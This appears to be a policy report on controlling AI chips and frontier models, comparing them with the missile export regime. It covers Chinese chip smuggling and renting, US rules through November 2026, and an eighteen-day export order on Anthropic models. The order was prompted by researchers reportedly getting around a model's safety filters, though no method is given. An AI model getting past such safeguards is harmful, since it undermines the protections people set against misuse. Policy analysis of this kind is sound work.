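The figures for renting are even less certain, because cloud providers don't publish their customers' nationalities. ChinaTalk listed known and suspected Chinese projects in foreign data centres, gave each a range of sizes, and added a multiplier for undiscovered projects. It then ran a simulation that drew random values from these ranges many times, and the median result was about 1 million H100-equivalents. The largest single source of uncertainty was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

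King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower limits for this amount. For the upper limit, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted sales to China, chips at companies that don't rent them out, and chips that American AI developers use. That left about 9 million that Chinese firms could in principle have rented. Her lower limit of 670,000 comes from deals that journalists and companies have disclosed, and she thinks the true figure is probably near it.

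| Source of Chinese compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling and resale, to end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Smuggling and resale | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | ChinaTalk |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| Remote access | Near the lower limit | 670,000 to 9 million | King |
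| Weaker chips sold legally since 2022 | 400,000 | Narrow, from company data | ChinaTalk |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | ChinaTalk |

By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese firms had access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100 chips. About two thirds of it came through the four routes around the controls, and remote access alone supplied more than Chinese chipmakers did. The two studies of smuggling are not independent of each other, since both draw on an earlier CNAS estimate for 2024.

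Not all of this compute is equally useful. Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, which makes large clusters of them harder to keep running. It seems that Chinese firms can train large models on rented chips, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The chips need to exchange data quickly with one another during training, but they sit in the same building, so the customer can be thousands of kilometres away. Carnegie's report shows that Alibaba and ByteDance were already training this way.

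The controls have had some effect despite the leaks. King estimates that the compute China owns in 2026 will be less than 5 percent of the American total. Smuggled chips also cost more, perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. But the controls have limited ownership of compute much more than use of it.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates how much stricter controls would widen the American lead in compute, measured as the compute installed in the United States against all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. If Washington enforced its rules on renting and smuggling and withdrew its licences for the H200, the American advantage in 2027 would double from sixfold to twelvefold. By 2030 it would rise to seventeenfold if Chinese chipmaking does badly, and fall to fivefold if it does well. Under a looser policy, with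 Chinese firms renting through American cloud companies, the advantage in 2030 would be threefold or fivefold. Enforcement therefore has its clearest effect over the next few years, after which the advantage depends mostly on how well Chinese chipmaking does.

### The American rules since 2022

The United States could refuse chips to China almost alone because its rules reach goods made abroad. TSMC can make a chip in Taiwan and ship it to Shenzhen without it passing through America, but under the foreign direct product rule the chip is still subject to American export law if its maker used certain American software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory does. A manufacturer that ignores the rule risks losing access to that equipment.

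Washington extended this reach to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. According to the law firm Blank Rome (2024), the American government treats any integrated circuit as a product of American technology, wherever it was made, so a foreign machine containing one can fall under the rule.

An MTCR partner has to persuade other governments to refuse a sale, whereas the United States can give orders directly to those governments' companies. This is faster and avoids the weakness of a promise only to consult. But the power lasts only as long as foreign manufacturers need American technology, and using it gives them a reason to look for alternatives.

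In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to apply the method to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers, which *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) discusses. Eighteen close allies could buy chips nearly freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries, including NATO members such as Poland, faced national caps. A typical cap was 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also covered the weights of some models.

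The US AI Diffusion Rule came closer than anything else to a worldwide system for allocating AI chips, but other countries had no say in it. American companies and foreign governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule's national caps would have limited resale by limiting how many spare chips any one country had, but they would also have penalised many countries for a risk that came from a few companies.

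When the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it unintentionally created doubt about an older requirement. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company itself was in another country. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether it still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026, when it published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

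Meanwhile Washington began to approve sales to China itself. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said that he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a chip with the arithmetic speed of the H100 and more memory. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of these sales. It limits shipments of a product to China to half the number that American customers receive. Buyers must also check their own customers, so that they don't rent the chips to prohibited users.

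These sales could easily have mattered more than smuggling. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that shipments at the full cap would raise China's processing power more than 250 percent above its projected 2026 level. US officials approved sales of nearly 900,000 chips in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). If all were H200s, they would roughly equal ChinaTalk's figure for everything Chinese firms had made for themselves.

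Far fewer chips arrived. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. In November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the shipments had stopped and none were planned, without giving a reason (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

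The episode gives reason to doubt the second premise of a supplier group, that its members will keep agreeing on whom to refuse. The United States spent three years asking the Dutch and Japanese governments to give up sales, then licensed its own leading company to sell to the same country. Its partners had no right to object or even to receive advance notice.

### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 a new American rule took effect that covers rented compute for the first time. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately, though the government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. It also formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule.

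An invented order shows how it works. Suppose a Malaysian company wants 2,000 B200 chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur.

1. The seller looks at the destination. Malaysia is one of five countries, with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, that now need a licence for advanced chips because Washington sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from them. The seller must therefore apply. If the buyer were the subsidiary of an American company, the seller would not need this licence but would have to file reports.
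2. The seller then asks who will use the chips. Wherever the data centre is, a separate licence is necessary if the seller knows that it will give a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another state under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). An American owner gets no exemption here.
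3. The data centre keeps counting after delivery. If it begins with European customers and later rents enough chips to Chinese companies to cross the threshold, its operator needs a licence for the change of use.
4. Officials decide each application case by case, without the strong presumption of denial that the MTCR applies to its most sensitive goods.

A chip's TPP is the number of arithmetic operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, 2,400 of the older A100s, or 300 of the newer B200s, which are roughly two and a half times as fast as H100s.

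This is a low limit by the standards of frontier AI. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. A cluster of 760 H100s would need about five months to perform that many operations at full speed, or about fifteen months at a third of full speed, which is more typical. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan have almost fifty times the computing power of such a cluster.

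The rule has several provisions against evasion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators must add up the compute in data centres that share work over a network as if they were one site. Sellers also can't use the normal exception in American export law for foreign products with a small share of American parts. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that an order from a designer in the restricted countries is harmless, which addresses cases like TSMC's sales to Sophgo, a supplier to Huawei.

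The rule also has gaps. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos and products, and an operator may find it hard to tell whether a customer is training a recommender or a language model. A Chinese firm could rent 7,000 H100s, 700 in each of ten unconnected data centres, without any operator needing a licence, although it couldn't easily use them together for one training run. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover chips in data centres inside the United States.

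Existing contracts will be the hardest cases. Carnegie found that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Data centres that already serve them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of such earlier arrangements contestable. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Whether officials grant most of these licences will be the first real evidence of the rule's strength.

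Enforcement has been weak before. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export-control agency, and that the department delayed sanctions for months. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November amid a scandal over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, its list of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence.

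### Why this is not yet a supplier regime

MTCR partners have promised one another to apply the same list and to consult before undercutting a refusal. No government has made such a promise about AI chips. The United States decides which countries it trusts and can change those decisions on its own. In July 2026, for instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates into a group of favoured countries. Under the November rule, states that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower trade status. These penalties come from outside the chip trade, much as Nordhaus's tariff came from outside the climate bargain. They may well work, but Malaysia and Singapore would be complying with American law under pressure rather than keeping to an agreement they had made.

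Allies also have different legal powers. Most governments control goods that leave their territory and have nothing as far-reaching as the American foreign direct product rule. Japanese law did not prevent the Tencent deal, because the chips stayed in Japan. In the European Union, member states make the licensing decisions. For reasons of public security, a state may control goods that are not on the common EU list, but the others need not follow. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted organisations in June 2025, almost three years after the first American controls.

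The Dutch and Japanese governments have come closest to aligning their controls with Washington's. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment, though they never published a text. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July, without naming China as the target. The Netherlands began to require them for its more advanced immersion lithography machines in September 2023. A year later it extended the requirement to two older models that American rules already covered, so the Dutch government again decided whether to license their export.

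Gaps remain because the three countries use different methods. The United States restricts particular Chinese factories as well as particular machines, and bars Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories. Dutch and Japanese controls mostly depend on the type of machine. A Chinese company that cannot buy an American etching tool may therefore be able to buy its Japanese equivalent, as with the tools for stacking chips, and foreign engineers can service equipment that Americans may not.

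Washington has tried to close the gaps by rewarding equivalent controls. Under the December 2024 rule, the American requirement doesn't apply to some exports from countries that are on an approved list or have equivalent controls. Blank Rome calls these exclusions "highly complex". The list included the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. An ally gets its own licensing authority back if it adopts roughly the rule that Washington would otherwise impose. This incentive is probably the most promising basis for a group, although the United States alone judges what counts as equivalent.

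The Wassenaar Arrangement, the general export-control group for conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, would be the obvious place to negotiate a common rule, but Russia is a member and can block one. The group dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan. Like the MTCR, it adds items to its list only by consensus, and Russia has blocked most proposals for new controls since the invasion of Ukraine. Russia is also a target of Western chip sanctions, so it would be restricting its own supply if it voted for tighter chip controls.

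Even a working Wassenaar Arrangement would demand less than the MTCR does. Its members report some of their refusals, and a member that approves a sale another has refused must inform the group afterwards but doesn't have to consult it first. During the Cold War, its predecessor, CoCom, gave every member a veto over sensitive sales to the Soviet bloc, but CoCom's members shared an enemy and a military alliance with the United States.

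Several governments have adopted controls on which Wassenaar is deadlocked. In 2025 the European Union added advanced computing chips, quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment to its common list, and Britain, Japan and others have adopted similar national rules. The wording of these rules is now fairly close, but the governments have no agreed way to revise it and no duty to respect one another's export licence refusals.

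### What three additions could do

A common list would stop a refused buyer from getting the same machine or server from a company in another member country. It would be most useful for chipmaking equipment, since the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make competing or complementary tools. It would add less for finished AI chips, since the four leading designers are all American. The list would also go out of date quickly. Nvidia took months to design chips that avoided the American thresholds of 2022 and 2023, and the US government, acting alone, took about a year to respond each time. A group that had to agree on each revision would probably be slower. It could reduce the delay by agreeing on a formula, such as a threshold that rises with the speed of the best chips on sale, and having technical staff calculate the updates. A list of goods would still not cover rented compute unless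 members also changed their laws on services.

Sharing refusals would help most where there are many sellers. Nvidia knows its direct customers, but dozens of server builders, distributors and cloud companies handle its chips afterwards. If Singapore refuses a suspicious buyer and tells nobody, the buyer can try again in Thailand. A common register of refused customers, with their owners and the addresses they used, would make the second attempt harder. The same register could cover rented compute, so that officials would notice a customer renting 700 chips in each of ten places. The monthly reports that American companies must file for the five listed countries could be a start.

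Registers depend on prompt reporting, and American auditors found in 2002 that most MTCR members reported late. A smuggler can also evade a register by setting up a new company, which can take only an afternoon. Cloud providers would have to run know-your-customer checks to verify who each customer is and who ultimately owns it, and governments would have to share commercial secrets with countries whose companies compete for the same business. Buchanan's argument for small clubs also applies here.

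On-chip checks would give governments information that doesn't depend on a customer's honesty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 proposed mechanisms and finds them at very different stages of development. Cloud companies already keep records of chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing, and regulators could use these now. Programs that analyse such records have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to disguise it.

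A simpler check would confirm a chip's location. A server in Singapore sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies using a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,000 km away, which rules out China. This check could have exposed Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips within days. It would not have affected the far larger number that Chinese firms rent, because a rented chip in Johor would pass the check. The check also cannot locate a chip that doesn't reply; it only shows that an inspection is needed.

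The most ambitious proposal is a meter inside the chip that counts its operations and stops it when a licence runs out. In one design, 10,000 small security circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Ansari says such metering still needs research because no working prototype exists. Existing chips have performance counters, but engineers built them to find faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari suggests aiming for a chip that shows inspectors if someone has interfered with it, a more modest goal than a tamper-proof chip.

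Evidence of tampering on a chip is useful only to someone who can examine the chip, and a state that refuses inspectors will not hand over its chips. Metering would therefore suit data centres in countries that cooperate, where it could show that a customer stayed within a licence.

It would also come late. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years before enough chips in use have the feature. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, by which time Huawei may be making far more chips of its own.

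## Restricting access to AI models

A chip has to cross a border before a buyer abroad can own it, but people all over the world can use a frontier model that stays on its developer's computers in the United States. In June 2026 the American government nevertheless put an export control on two named models. The control lasted eighteen days and is the best test so far of whether a government can deny foreigners access to a model.

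### Three kinds of access

The developer of a hosted model can close one account or withdraw the whole model within hours, and can restore access about as quickly. A government with legal power over the developer can order it to do this. Closing an account doesn't take back what the user already has, such as working code. Developers don't know all their users. For example, cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell access to Anthropic's models, and many smaller firms build products on them.

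A developer can keep its model weights private, and a government may be able to forbid their transfer, but neither can undo publication. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

Running an AI model takes far fewer chips than training one, so chip controls can hardly stop someone who has its weights from running it. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs a terabyte of memory, which 13 H100s can provide. The American rule of November 2026 on rented compute starts at about 760 H100s, enough to hold 58 copies of that model. Chip controls can still limit how many people the holder serves and how large a successor it trains.

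Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the hardest kind of access to cut off in time. A company that opened 1,000 accounts with a stronger developer and collected 100 answers a day through each would have a million answers after ten days. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and a million tokens cost $50, they would cost $100,000. The stronger developer can watch for such patterns, limit the number of requests or hide the model's step-by-step working. But if it noticed and closed every account after eight days, the company would keep 800,000 answers, and nobody could remove what its model learned from them.

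### The order of June 2026

Anthropic had restricted its Mythos models from the start. It announced the first in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, because the model was better than human security experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. By June, 200 institutions in 15 countries had access to this preview to look for weaknesses, according to *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), an Al Jazeera report republished by Grenada Chronicle.

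On 9 June the company released two products based on one new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters that block requests for dangerous help.

A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up government reviews of new frontier models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that Anthropic gave the government a preview. 9to5Mac cites an Axios report that the administration had tried and failed to stop the release.

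Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's filters, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassey, passed the finding to officials. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the United States and its own employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control on specific AI models.

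Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed online.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the organisations as American and said they run and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had stayed offline, returned worldwide the next day.

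Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement. It also reports that Australian security agencies had received access to the Mythos preview only two weeks before the order and were still without Mythos when Fable returned.

### Whether the order was justified

Lutnick did not specify the threat in his first letter. An administration official told Axios that another company's claim to have bypassed the safeguards had alarmed the government. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers the department cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows officials to tell a company that it needs a licence because its goods might reach military intelligence services in countries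 such as China and Russia.

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards, so a reported gap in them was alarming. On 12 June officials couldn't know how far the gap went. They could restore access later if they were wrong, but the damage from an attack on a bank or a power grid might last.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through an open process set out in law and based on technical facts. The company also considered the finding minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also written a demonstration attack on one of those flaws, and every other model in the company's tests could do the same,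 including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. If Anthropic is right, the order withheld nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose main new product was offline. The German broadcaster DW notes that the company had filed plans to sell shares to the public only days earlier, so it had a strong commercial reason to play the problem down. But government testers examined the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extremely strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency on 12 June. The new filter blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before.

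Outsiders also had reason to wonder about the government's motives. HSF Kramer writes that the government had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how officials used its models, and the two were in court over it. A published standard that applied to every developer would have made the June order easier to judge.

No such standard existed. Anthropic warned that if one narrow gap justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) likewise argues that rules which assume perfect safeguards may be incompatible with having useful frontier models. The MTCR's members faced a similar choice when they set its payload and range threshold, which left smaller rockets under looser rules.

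Anthropic is drafting a scale for such gaps with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would score each gap on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion is a test of foreign availability, and the June finding would probably score low on it. However, companies are writing this scale for their own products, while governments wrote the MTCR's list for their exporters.

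### Why Anthropic could not separate its users

An ordinary export licence concerns a known buyer, but a hosted model may have hundreds of millions of users. The developer usually knows a user's email address, payment method and rough location. None of these shows citizenship; a Canadian may live in Boston, for example. The users also share the same machines. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls selective enforcement on such a service impractical.

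The order covered foreigners inside the United States because American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. Universities and defence companies can apply this rule to a few dozen researchers by checking their passports.

The order also set no minimum level of use. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 60 million of them foreign, and its check of identity documents wrongly passes one foreigner in a hundred. The service would still admit 600,000 foreign nationals, each of whom would need a licence. The November rule on rented compute avoids this problem by setting a threshold. A similar threshold for models could limit the rule to customers who send very large numbers of requests, whom a developer can check individually. It would do little to stop a single skilled attacker, who may need only a few requests.

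Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' nationality. The next such order might therefore be easier to follow, but the company would have to collect identity data from people around the world. Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. If the company had been able to apply the order exactly, it would have cut off a British official defending hospital computers but not an American criminal.

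The order's legal basis is doubtful too. Mayer Brown points out that the order contradicts the export agency's long-standing advice on remote access, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the agency power over such access. Lutnick's department acted as if it already had that power. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, partly on these grounds. The November rule is more conventional because its licence requirement applies to the chips.

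### How allies reacted

The order applied equally to China and to countries the United States shares intelligence with. Two days later, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

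G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" about the difference in treatment. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, described the order as a wake-up call about the dangers of AI but also as "strictly nationalist". A European Commission spokesman said no solution should discriminate against partners.

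Macron also argued that the order hurt the United States, since nobody would buy American AI that Washington might shut off at any moment (Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) makes a similar point about investors, because the value of Anthropic and OpenAI depends on customers worldwide adopting their best models. American limits on drone exports encouraged other countries to build drone industries, and limits on model access could encourage them to develop their own models. But a country can buy a drone from Turkey, whereas in June 2026 no company outside the United States offered a hosted model as capable as Fable 5.

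At Evian the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give chosen countries or companies access to the most advanced American models, mainly to strengthen their cyber defences. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto describes it as a reported American-led coalition. It also notes that the other members wanted more technology of their own. The leaders disclosed few details.

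The MTCR has no procedure for a complaint like the allies'. Its partners promise to consult each other before selling something another partner has refused to sell, but they do not have to consult before refusing a sale themselves. This suited the founders, who were mostly suppliers worried about buyers elsewhere. With hosted frontier models, the allies are the buyers. They would want advance notice of a refusal, a right to reply, and continued service for their hospitals and security agencies in the meantime.

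They also have little to withhold in return, at least in this layer of the supply chain. American companies offer the strongest hosted models, so Washington needed no other government's agreement in June. But it does need the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea for controls on chipmaking equipment and memory. Those countries could ask for assured access to models in exchange for aligning their chip controls. A supplier group would then have the kind of private benefit recommended in club theory.

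The order also applied to only one developer. Customers who lost Fable 5 could move to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which needed no licence. Two weeks later OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, but said it didn't think this kind of process "should become the long-term default". HSF Kramer doubts that the review system is really voluntary when the government can impose export controls at the last minute. When a government restricts one company at a time, competitors in the same country can take its customers, which is the kind of undercutting that the MTCR tries to prevent between countries.

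### How soon an open-weight model catches up

A customer who loses access to a hosted model can also switch to one with downloadable weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in October, of six to seven months, for the cyber skills that had worried officials in June.

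By these estimates, an open-weight model would match Fable 5's overall abilities in about September 2026 and its cybersecurity skills in December or January. If the order had stayed in force, it would therefore have kept those cybersecurity skills from foreign attackers for six or seven months.

Refusing to supply a model has a different effect from refusing to supply chips. In the earlier example of ten suppliers, outsiders had to build more factories to replace the missing chips. An open-weight developer can supply the whole world with copies at almost no cost, so a customer refused a model can still get as many copies as it needs, but of a worse model until the next good open-weight release.

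Benchmark scores may make the gap look shorter than it is in practice. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests. Raschka also compared only public models, and the leading American companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. But a hosted model with strong filters may be less useful to an attacker than a somewhat weaker open-weight model with none. Whoever holds the weights decides whether any filters run, and can retrain the model to comply with requests it used to refuse.

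Pushing users from a hosted service to open weights also makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic could discover that a cell in Yemen was using Claude for missile software because the requests passed through its computers. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks. If the same cell ran an open-weight model on rented or smuggled chips, no developer would see its requests.

A delay of six or seven months can still be valuable if defenders use it to find and fix software flaws. The June order interrupted this work because it also cut off the trusted partners who were using Mythos 5 for defence. Foreign partners not on the 26 June list had to wait longer for access. To use such a delay well, a supplier group would have to readmit foreign defenders quickly.

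### Distillation

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers in their terms of service to use it to build competing products, but suing a company in China for breaking those terms is difficult.

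Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several.

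This disagreement matters for any rule on access. If Chinese progress comes mainly from distillation, Chinese developers can start copying each American model only once it is released, so they can follow closely but will struggle to overtake. Releasing a model first to a few trusted partners would then delay the copies. If Chinese developers would have made most of the progress by themselves, a restricted release loses American companies customers and gains little time.

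The public evidence doesn't settle whether Chinese companies copy American models in ways that American lawyers would forbid. The best American open-weight model is further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one, which could be due to such copying or to Chinese companies putting more effort into open-weight models. A better test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind after American developers close the accounts they suspect of copying.

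A common register of suspicious customers, like the one that could help with chips, would make account closures more effective. The few American companies that sell frontier models could share one without a treaty. Governments would have to take part if the accounts belonged to front companies in Singapore or Dubai, because only local authorities could trace the owners.

### Where American and Chinese law draw the line

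The United States had a published rule on AI model weights for less than two years and never enforced it. In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could still send weights to most destinations. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, even if the closed model's training had passed the threshold.

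The last exemption automatically raised the threshold for control as open-weight models improved, much as a formula could for chips. Members of a supplier group would still have to agree on how to compare two models, and developers would dispute the results.

On 19 November 2026 the government removed the classification along with most of the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster reports. Export law still restricts supplying weights to foreign military and intelligence users, and the Commerce Department can still send an order to a single company, as it did in June. But developers no longer have a published threshold for working out in advance which models need a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that officials could use a temporary classification to publish the technical features that worry them.

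A rule against publishing weights would also face an obstacle in American courts, because the US constitution protects speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and that any licensing system should include protections for speech either way.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry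 said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The United States and China have taken nearly opposite approaches to controlling access to models. In June the United States treated the use of a hosted model as an export, and in November it dropped its special rule for weights. China proposes to control the transfer of a model abroad but not hosted use. A joint rule would have to start from a common definition of an export, which the MTCR's founders could largely take for granted.

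Neither government restricts weights that are already public, and the MTCR's Annex similarly exempts information in the public domain. That exemption does the missile regime little harm, because someone with a published paper on rocket engines still has to build the rocket. A model's weights are the finished product, and anyone who downloads them needs only chips to run the model. If a supplier group for models copied the exemption, its refusals would matter only for models ahead of the best open-weight one. In December 2026, those are roughly the models that developers released in the previous three months, or in the previous six to seven months for cyber skills.

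## What voluntary AI commitments have delivered

A supplier group can do little about a model that anyone can download, or about a country that uses AI but exports none. A wide code could help in both cases by setting out what a careful developer should do before releasing a model, collecting reports in a common form, and including governments and companies that have nothing to withhold. No AI agreement copies the Hague Code, but four arrangements are close enough to compare: the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, the declarations of the AI summits, and the European Union's code of practice.

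| Arrangement | Who signs | What they must report | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Code | 145 states | Yearly declaration, notice before each launch | Other subscribers, informally | Complaints |
| Hiroshima code | Any eligible organisation; 35 reported in 2026 | Yearly answers to a questionnaire | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | A published safety framework | Outside researchers | Bad publicity |
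| Summit declarations | Governments | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| EU code of practice | Companies, 26 at the start | Safety framework, a report on each model, serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Orders and fines under the AI Act |

### Reports under the Hiroshima code

The G7 governments began the Hiroshima process in May 2023, during Japan's presidency, and their ministers adopted its code of conduct that December. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) explains that the code turns eleven general principles into more specific steps for developers. The G7 defined the systems covered only loosely, as "the most advanced AI systems", probably so that the text could keep up with the technology. A company therefore has no threshold to check its model against, whereas a missile exporter does.

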